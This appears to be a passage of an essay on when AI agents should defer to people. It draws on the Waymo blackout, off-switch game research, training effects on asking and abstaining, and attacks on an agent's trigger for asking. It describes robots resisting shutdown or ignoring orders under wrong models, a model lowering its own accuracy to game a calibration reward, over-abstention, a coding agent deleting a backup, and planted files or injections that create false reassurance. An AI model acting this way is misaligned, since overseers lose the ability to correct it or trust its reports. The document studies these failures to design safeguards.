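Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that experts first suspected the cars had lost their mobile connection. Waymo instead blames the number of requests. It had introduced the confirmation checks early on, as a precaution, and had not adapted them to the size of its fleet. But the backlog can't explain everything, because the car at the substation was blocking traffic more than two hours before requests surged.

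Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars started having trouble. The timeline supports this, since almost an hour passed between the surge and the suspension, while cars blocked an ambulance and a fire crew. However, reports to the city peaked after the suspension, so refusing new passengers did not quickly clear the cars already on the road.

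Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for major failures. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that Cummings and Koopman both favour extra permits once a fleet grows beyond a certain size. Outsiders can't easily judge a company's spare capacity. In February, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars (Waymo, 2026). That could be enough if cars rarely ask for help, but Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies in the Senate inquiry disclosed how often its assistants step in.

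Smith suggests that poor handling of the queue may have made the delays worse. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as a separate case.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights. It can also mark a whole region as blacked out, so the cars have more context and need fewer confirmations.

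### Hearings and new rules

At a California Public Utilities Commission hearing on 9 January 2026, Waymo declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo released the figures for stops three weeks later.

San Francisco's supervisors questioned Waymo on 2 March. The company apologised and described a new system for deciding which problems to handle first. But according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's summary of the hearing, Waymo would not disclose how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity. City officials and Waymo agreed that the company relied too much on emergency crews to move its cars. Waymo knows of two cases during the power cut, while the city has records of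 at least four.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules in April. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists several that bear on the failures in December:

- Companies must respond to calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds.
- When officials close off an emergency zone, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes.
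- Companies must report cars that become immobilised.
- The DMV can limit the size of a company's fleet when public safety requires it.

The 30-second limit would have helped the dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on the phone. But it applies to calls from people, not a car's own requests, which could still wait much longer.

San Diego's transit agency cited the power cut when it objected to Waymo's plans to expand. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) rejected the objection as outside its scope because road safety is the DMV's responsibility. It approved the expansion in August. Before the approval, commission staff asked Waymo how it would protect passengers during major disruptions.

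The cars have since hesitated both too little and too much. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways in November 2026, partly because three of its cars had entered a closed construction zone. A week after the ban took effect, Waymo paused its San Francisco service because cars had got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams, according to Campbell (2026) in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. Neither report links these incidents to the changes Waymo made after the power cut, but a company that makes its cars less hesitant at dark traffic signals has to make sure they don't also become less hesitant at road closures.

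### When one event surprises many agents

Companies can usually rely on their agents needing help at different times, but not when one event surprises all of them. If a cloud provider renamed its servers overnight, thousands of database agents could find the same mismatch in the same minute, and each would be right to ask.

Imagine a large fleet whose staff can answer 90 requests a minute. After a power cut, 150 arrive every minute. After ten minutes,

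requests waiting = (150 − 90) × 10 = 600

wait for a new request = 600 / 90 ≈ 6.7 minutes

The wait grows by 40 seconds for every minute the surge lasts. If requests then fell to a normal rate of 30 a minute, the staff would need another ten minutes to clear the backlog.

This calculation assumes that waiting cars don't cause further requests, but a stopped car can cause the cars behind it to request help too. If every ten waiting cars led to one extra request a minute, about 1,030 requests would be waiting after ten minutes instead of 600.

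Hiring enough people for the worst case is expensive. If each answer takes 30 seconds, the company needs 15 people on a normal day and 75 during the surge. Reserves help most if they start early. If staffing rises from 45 to 75 only after ten minutes, the backlog stops growing but doesn't shrink until the surge ends. Clearing it in 20 minutes while the surge continues would take 90 people. An alert that detects a surge in its first minute can therefore considerably reduce the number of people needed.

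Sharing answers helps much more. Suppose 80% of the requests are about whether to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. One answer sent to the whole fleet would settle 480 of the 600 waiting requests and cut new ones to 30 a minute. The original staff could clear the rest in two minutes. Waymo's blackout marking works similarly.

If a shared answer is wrong, the mistake reaches every car. During the San Francisco power cut, police directed traffic by hand at some intersections, where following the four-way-stop rule could have been a mistake. A shared answer should therefore come with conditions that each car checks, such as that no officer is present, and a car should ask a person when those conditions don't hold.

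The order in which staff answer requests also matters. If they answer in order of arrival, a car in front of an ambulance waits almost seven minutes, as long as any other car. Moving its request to the front of the queue requires no extra staff and delays everyone else by less than a second.

Finally, the company can limit how long a car waits before it takes a default action. With a limit of two minutes, no more than 300 cars would ever be waiting. But staff would still answer only 90 of the 150 requests that arrive each minute in a surge, so cars would take the default action in the other 40% of cases. The default therefore has to be safe without anyone's help, even though designers may expect it to be used rarely.

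### When stopping is dangerous

When an automated car can't continue, it falls back to a state that engineers call the *minimal risk condition*. Smith has argued for years that the industry's definition of this state needs a minimum standard. In Smith's view, a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't, has not reached a safe state. Such a car arguably belongs in a lower category of automation that still depends on a person to take over.

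To choose a fallback, a designer can list the states that the agent could reach without taking the doubtful action, estimate the harm of staying in each one, and pick the least harmful. The estimate has to include harm to other people, and it depends on how long the wait will be. Suppose that stopping in a traffic lane does 1 unit of harm per minute, while pulling over to the kerb does 3 units in total. Pulling over is then better for any wait longer than three minutes. A car that learned to wait in its lane when replies took 20 seconds would do the wrong thing in the seven-minute queue. The company could avoid this by sending each car the current waiting time.

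The fallback shouldn't depend on whatever has just failed. A depot is a safe place for a robotaxi, but some of Waymo's facilities lost power in the same outage. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. A car with no charge can't pull over. A mobile network failure would be worse, because the cars could neither ask for help nor receive an order to leave the road.

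Software agents can also get stuck halfway through a task. An agent that stops between taking money out of one account and adding it to another leaves the money missing, so it should finish or reverse the transfer before it waits. If the agent wouldn't be able to do either, as with the backup that a coding agent deleted during an unfinished migration, it should settle its doubts before it starts.

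### The person who answers

The wording of a request can affect how well people answer it. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, AAAI 2022) tested this with photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. An AI system sorted the photographs into those with and without animals, and passed the ones it was unsure about to a person. The researchers showed each of 198 people 80 of these images, and varied whether they saw the AI's prediction and whether they learned that the AI had deferred.

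When people saw neither the AI's prediction nor a message that it had deferred, they were right 58.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When they learned only that the AI had deferred, their accuracy rose to 61.9%. Bondi and colleagues suspect that the message made people expect a hard image and concentrate more. Across all conditions, showing the AI's prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%.

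The predictions did harm because people relied on them most when they were unsure. Seeing a prediction raised agreement with the AI by about 12 percentage points when people were less confident in their answers and 5 points when they were more confident. The same images also tended to be hard for both the AI and the participants. When the AI was right, people mostly agreed with it already, so its prediction raised their accuracy by only 5.1 points. When it was wrong, showing only the prediction lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points, to below chance.

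This suggests that the database agent should describe what it found without saying it thinks the table is safe to delete. The evidence is indirect, though, because animal photographs are very different from databases. Bondi and colleagues don't expect the same pattern to hold for every task or level of expertise.

A later study, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and Banovic, 2025), found a less encouraging effect. It compared clinicians working alone, with AI predictions, and with a system that hid its unreliable predictions. Hiding those predictions undid part of the harm caused by wrong ones. But when clinicians learned that the AI had abstained, they missed significantly more conditions and undertreated patients, especially if they had not used AI in their practice before. Perhaps some of them took the missing prediction as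 a sign that there was little to find. If so, a message that the AI "could not tell" might work better than one that it "made no prediction", but this would need testing.

People may also answer less carefully when they get too many questions, which is called *approval fatigue*. A developer who has approved 50 harmless commands may approve the next one without reading it. In the earlier example, the developer gave the wrong answer 2% of the time, and the average loss from asking was 22 minutes, including the damage from those answers. If fatigue raised the error rate to 10%, the average loss would rise to 70 minutes, mostly from orders the developer had wrongly told the agent to delete.

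A needless question can therefore do more harm than wasting a minute, because it makes the person's next answer less reliable. Agents could collect minor questions into one message and send a separate, clearly marked message about any action they can't undo, so that a question about deleting customers' orders isn't overlooked in a list of questions about file names.

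## Incentives and attacks that weaken asking

An agent has less reason to ask a person who answers carelessly. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how large this effect is in a simple game between a person and a robot. The same reasoning applies to any agent that could check with someone before it acts.

### The off-switch game

The robot is considering one action and doesn't know how much the person would value the result. It can take the action at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants whatever is best for the person, so both get the same payoff.

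Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. An accurate person allows it when it is good and blocks it when it is bad. The options are then worth

acting = 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

stopping = 0

deferring = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

If the person makes the wrong choice a quarter of the time, deferring is worth

0.75 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.25 × 0.4 × 20 = 2.5

That still beats stopping, and would until the person erred about 43% of the time. But the benefit of deferring vanishes as the robot becomes certain.

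| Robot's probability that the action is good | Acting | Deferring to an accurate person | Deferring to a person who errs a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 6.25 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 7.5 |

A robot that is certain its action is right gains nothing by waiting for an accurate person's decision. If the person is less accurate, acting alone can become the better choice before the robot is certain, at about 86% confidence in one case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because it knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving.

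A designer could make the robot doubt itself more than the evidence warrants, so that it defers more. In the paper's simulations, this made the robot less useful, and more so when it had more actions to choose from.

The game also assumes that asking carries no penalty. If each question carried a penalty of 1, the robot that was 99% sure would not ask even an accurate person, because it would gain only 0.2 from the answer.

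*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops another assumption, that the person knows everything the agent knows. In one example, an agent has code for deleting files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the agent knows which system the code was written for. Code that matches the system scores 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. New code crashes the old system and scores −5, while old code fails harmlessly on the new system and scores −1. All four combinations are equally likely.

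If the agent always waits for approval, the person does best by allowing the code only on the new system, for an average of 1. The pair does better, averaging 1.75, if the agent runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code. So a helpful agent can have a reason not to ask, even when the person is rational. If the agent could tell the person which code it had, the person could make every decision and the average would rise to 2. This is another reason for the database agent to report what it found when it asks. But Garber and colleagues prove that communication too limited to convey everything can make the agent defer less than it would with no communication.

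### Confident agents with wrong models

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's beliefs about what people value are sound. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a programming error can make a robot ignore orders. In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The person knows the risky action's true value and gives an order. In 10% of cases, the robot's code has a plus sign where there should be a minus, so it values the risky action at 2 or 54. Both values are greater than 1, so that robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders.

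The bug and the bad outcome coincide in 5% of cases, and each of those cases loses 50. Even if every other case earned the maximum of 2, the average would be −0.6. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot calculates that obeying would be a serious mistake. If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to obey the switch, the person can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, and the average is 0.9. But the average can turn negative again if the robot can find a route that avoids the switch. Carey therefore recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module that the rest of the system has no incentive to remove.

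An agent without a bug may also stop deferring once it has learned enough, a problem called *fully updated deference*. The agent defers because the person knows something it doesn't, but it could learn the same thing by watching what people do, and then it would have no reason to defer. If it foresees this, it may resist being switched off now so that it can learn first and act later. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this as a response from Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, to the Berkeley centre led by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper.

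In the game, the robot has an incentive not to defer to the person if it has more reliable evidence about whether the action is good. Using evidence that is right 95% of the time is worth 5.3, while deferring to the person, who errs a quarter of the time, is worth only 2.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that other sources of information could give a robot a reason to disable its off switch.

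Defenders of the approach reply that an agent which has correctly learned what people want should sometimes overrule a mistaken order. The agent can learn this only if people's true wishes are among the possibilities it considers. Critics answer that nobody knows how to guarantee that, and that an off switch is supposed to protect people when those wishes are missing. The critics seem right about this. Suppose the database agent considers only two possibilities, that the developer wants a fast deletion or that the developer wants one that doesn't slow down other programs. More evidence will make it surer of one or the other, but it will never conclude that the developer wants to keep the orders. The pessimistic agent also can't take into account anything missing from its models.

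### Corrections that no hypothesis explains

A wrong model can sometimes be detected because people do things it can't explain. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers a person's preferences from their orders and then decides whether to follow each order. When people make mistakes, this robot can do better than one that always obeys. But if its model leaves out something people care about, it disobeys too often and can do worse than the obedient robot. If its model includes irrelevant extra features, it obeys more often and still does well in the end.

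A robot may receive an order that its model of what people want can't explain. Suppose the robot assumes that people care only about speed, and either like it or dislike it. It can move slowly, at medium speed or fast, and the person orders medium. Someone who likes speed would have chosen fast, and someone who dislikes it would have chosen slow, so the person must care about something else or have made a mistake.

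Milli and colleagues turn this into a test. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether its model could have explained each one on its own. If the model could explain nearly all of them, the robot starts using its own judgment. Otherwise it keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when its model lacked features, and just as well when no features were missing.

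Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, measure the mismatch by degrees. Their robot estimates what the person wants, θ, together with a confidence β in its ability to explain the person's behaviour:

P(what the person does | θ, β) ∝ e^(−β × cost under θ)

The robot expects the person to choose the best option under θ nearly always when β is high, and to choose at random when β is 0. In the example with three speeds, suppose the best speed has a penalty of 0, the medium one 1 and the worst one 2. With β at 2, the chance of a medium order is about 12%, whether the person likes or dislikes speed. With β at 0, it is 33%. A medium order is therefore about 2.8 times as likely if β is 0, meaning that the robot can't explain the person's behaviour, as it is if β is 2. One such order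 could easily be a slip, but three in a row are about 23 times as likely with β at 0.

Bobu and colleagues studied a robot arm that moved cups from a shelf to a table. Its model of human preferences covered efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When a person guided the arm to keep the cup near the table, the robot identified the right preference with fairly high confidence, although the movement was imperfect. When a simulated demonstration kept the cup away from a person's body, which the model did not cover, the robot had low confidence in every hypothesis. The researchers suggest that a robot working with someone should then stop and ask.

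They also suggest that a robot working close to a person could ignore corrections it can't explain. That is sensible if someone bumps the arm by accident. But if the database agent's model didn't include customers' orders, the agent would ignore a developer shouting "stop" when it most needed correction.

Detection can also fail because a flexible model can find some explanation for almost any single correction. Bobu and colleagues therefore expect that a robot will need many varied corrections before it notices that no explanation fits them all. The database agent would likewise learn little from ten routine jobs about the day it connects to the live shop.

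Carey describes a worse failure, where the robot's world model treats two different actions as one. Suppose the developer always archives old rows, and the agent records both archiving and deleting as "clearing". The agent predicts the developer perfectly, passes the test by Milli and colleagues, and then deletes the rows. It detects no conflict because its description leaves out the difference between archiving and deleting, much as the CoinRun agent's internal state apparently left out the coin.

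### What training teaches about asking

Language models mostly learn when to ask from the rewards they get in training. If training penalizes questions, a model can learn not to ask them. Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues trained a simulated household robot to fetch objects in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025). A user might ask for "the cup" in a home with several cups, so the robot had to ask yes-or-no questions to find the right one. The table shows results in homes the robot had not seen before.

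| Training reward | Success | Questions asked, relative to the minimum needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for success, minus 0.01 per step | 0% | 0 |
| Rewards for useful intermediate steps | 34.9% | 3.8 times |
| The above rewards combined, plus a reward for useful questions and a penalty for exceeding a question budget | 89.8% | 2.6 times |

With the simplest reward, each question used up a step and so lowered the reward by 0.01, while the robot never earned the reward of 10 that might have made asking worthwhile. The deduction may not be the main cause, since a robot that never succeeds has little to learn from anyway. The best reward still produced far more questions than necessary. Allowing more questions before the penalty began raised success further but also increased the number of questions.

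Training can also teach models to ask too few questions. In one reinforcement learning run in *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 training episodes. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of the cases that needed two or three.

Rewarding every question has the opposite problem, because a useless question gets the same reward as a good one. *Clarify or Answer* (2026) found that without a reward for novelty, its model tended to ask generic or redundant questions. But some encouragement to ask may be necessary. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) found that removing a bonus for deciding correctly whether to ask made the model ask less often and roughly doubled the failure rate of its questions. In one common failure, the model wrote a question and then made up the user's answer.

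Rewarding an agent only for better results could teach it that asking is pointless if it hasn't yet learned to use the answers. *CLEAT* (2026) points out that a question's value depends on what the agent does with the answer. For example, an agent that asks how a coin landed but ignores the answer still guesses correctly only half the time.

Penalising mistakes but not "I don't know" can also teach a model to stop answering questions it would get right. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, studied training that gives 1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With λ at 4, a model should answer whenever it is more than 80% likely to be right. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering a set of easy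 questions fell from nearly 100% to below 1%. When they forced it to answer those questions, it was still right at least 94% of the time.

Training on the hard questions made the model less likely to answer the easy ones too. When the researchers removed the hard questions' effect on the reward, the model kept answering the easy ones. Once the model had almost stopped answering, it was also hard to retrain, because training changes the probability of answering, p, by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), which is about 30 times smaller at 0.8% than at 50%. The usual penalty for drifting too far from the original model weakens by the same factor. A larger model recovered, but only after more than 6,000 steps. The average reward rises towards zero as the model stops answering, so a developer watching it would see an apparent improvement.

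These models refused to answer and had nobody to ask, so the result applies only indirectly to agents with a mentor. An agent penalized for mistakes but not for questions might similarly learn to hand over every task, including those it could do well.

Che and colleagues also show that training can change the threshold a designer chose. A popular method rescales rewards within each group of attempts. When answers have become rare, this makes the penalty for a wrong answer equal to the reward for a right one. A designer who set λ at 4.5 would want the model to answer only above 82% confidence, but the training would push it towards answering above 50%. The common scheme of 1, −1 and 0 has that 50% threshold from the start, as *TIAR* (2026) notes, while the database agent needed a threshold of about 98%.

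Their solution is to have the model always answer in training and report its confidence, and to reward it separately for being right and for accurate confidence. The designer applies the threshold only when the model is in use, so it can differ between a test server and a live shop. In the small model, this raised the share of questions answered from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal state, so they have not shown that the method works for confidence the model states in words. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) instead trains a model with many penalties for asking a question. The trained model asked more often when a request was ambiguous, and its average reward improved at every penalty level.

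### Vague predictions

Training can also weaken the surprise signal. Suppose an agent predicts a number, states the spread of error it expects, and is wrong by 4 units. An error at least that large should happen about once in 16,000 predictions if the stated spread was 1, but about 42% of the time if it was 5. An agent that loses reward whenever its trigger fires can avoid the penalty by predicting better or, much more easily, by stating a wider spread.

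Penalising surprisal instead of alarms helps, because vague predictions raise surprisal when errors are small. If the agent predicts a normal distribution, a standard deviation of 5 instead of 1 adds about 1.6 bits of surprisal when the agent is off by 1 unit, but removes almost 9 bits when it is off by 4. If those were the only two errors, the vague prediction would lower average surprisal only if the larger one happened more than about one time in six. An agent that mostly sees small errors would do better to state a narrow spread, and its trigger for asking would still work.

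Even a score that rewards honest reports of confidence can encourage bad performance if the agent controls what it is predicting. Che and colleagues prove this for a reward that depends only on how accurate the model's stated confidence is. A model that is right 40% of the time and reports 40% confidence scores 0.76 on average. If it deliberately lowers its accuracy to 10% and reports 10%, it scores 0.91. Like the agent in the dark room, it has made what it observes easier to predict. Adding a large enough reward for correct answers removes this incentive.

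A designer can test for vague predictions by counting how often the outcome falls within the stated spread. If the spread is one standard deviation of a bell curve, this should happen about 68% of the time. If it happens almost every time, the spread is too wide and the trigger will miss real conflicts.

### Attacks on the trigger

An attacker who can influence what an agent observes can also influence when it asks. Anthropic describes *prompt injection*, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent has to process, such as an email. Even without instructions, a false observation could be enough to make the agent stop or keep it from stopping.

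False alarms waste people's time and delay work, which may be all the attacker wants. Robotaxis in San Francisco overloaded their remote staff even without an attacker. False alarms can also hide a real conflict, because people pay less attention after many needless questions and some triggers adapt to past surprises. Suppose an agent asks only when an observation's surprise score is in the top 1% of all those it has seen. After 1,000 ordinary observations, 20 planted ones with very high scores would fill that top 1%, and the agent would no longer ask about a real conflict with a lower score.

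False reassurance is more dangerous when the next action can't be undone. After seeing the orders, the database agent puts the probability that it is on the live shop's server at 44.7%. It then finds a settings file that labels the server as a test server. The agent would find this label 95% of the time on a real test server, and 10% of the time on the live one because an attacker might have changed the file. The probability of the live shop falls to about 8%, but deleting would still lose 47 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. If a second file has the same label and the agent treats it as independent evidence, the probability drops to 0.9% and the agent deletes the table. But an attacker who changed one file could have changed both, in which case the probability is still about 8%.

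An attacker can also target the agent's memory. *CAPTURE* covers the case where a planted preference resembles a real change of mind. Asking the user can settle which it is, if the attacker can't also forge the reply. So the agent should ask through a channel that the suspicious material can't reach, and should not accept a sentence in a file as the developer's permission.

Anthropic trains its models to recognise injections, monitors real use for attacks and hires outside testers, but says that even together these measures do not guarantee protection. It also says there is no rigorous, standard way to compare how well agents resist injections or how reliably they report uncertainty. For the few actions that could do lasting damage, always requiring a person's approval is safer than relying on the agent to notice something unexpected, because false reassurance can't switch off the requirement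 if separate software enforces it. The person still needs a way to check the server independently, or the same false file could fool them too.
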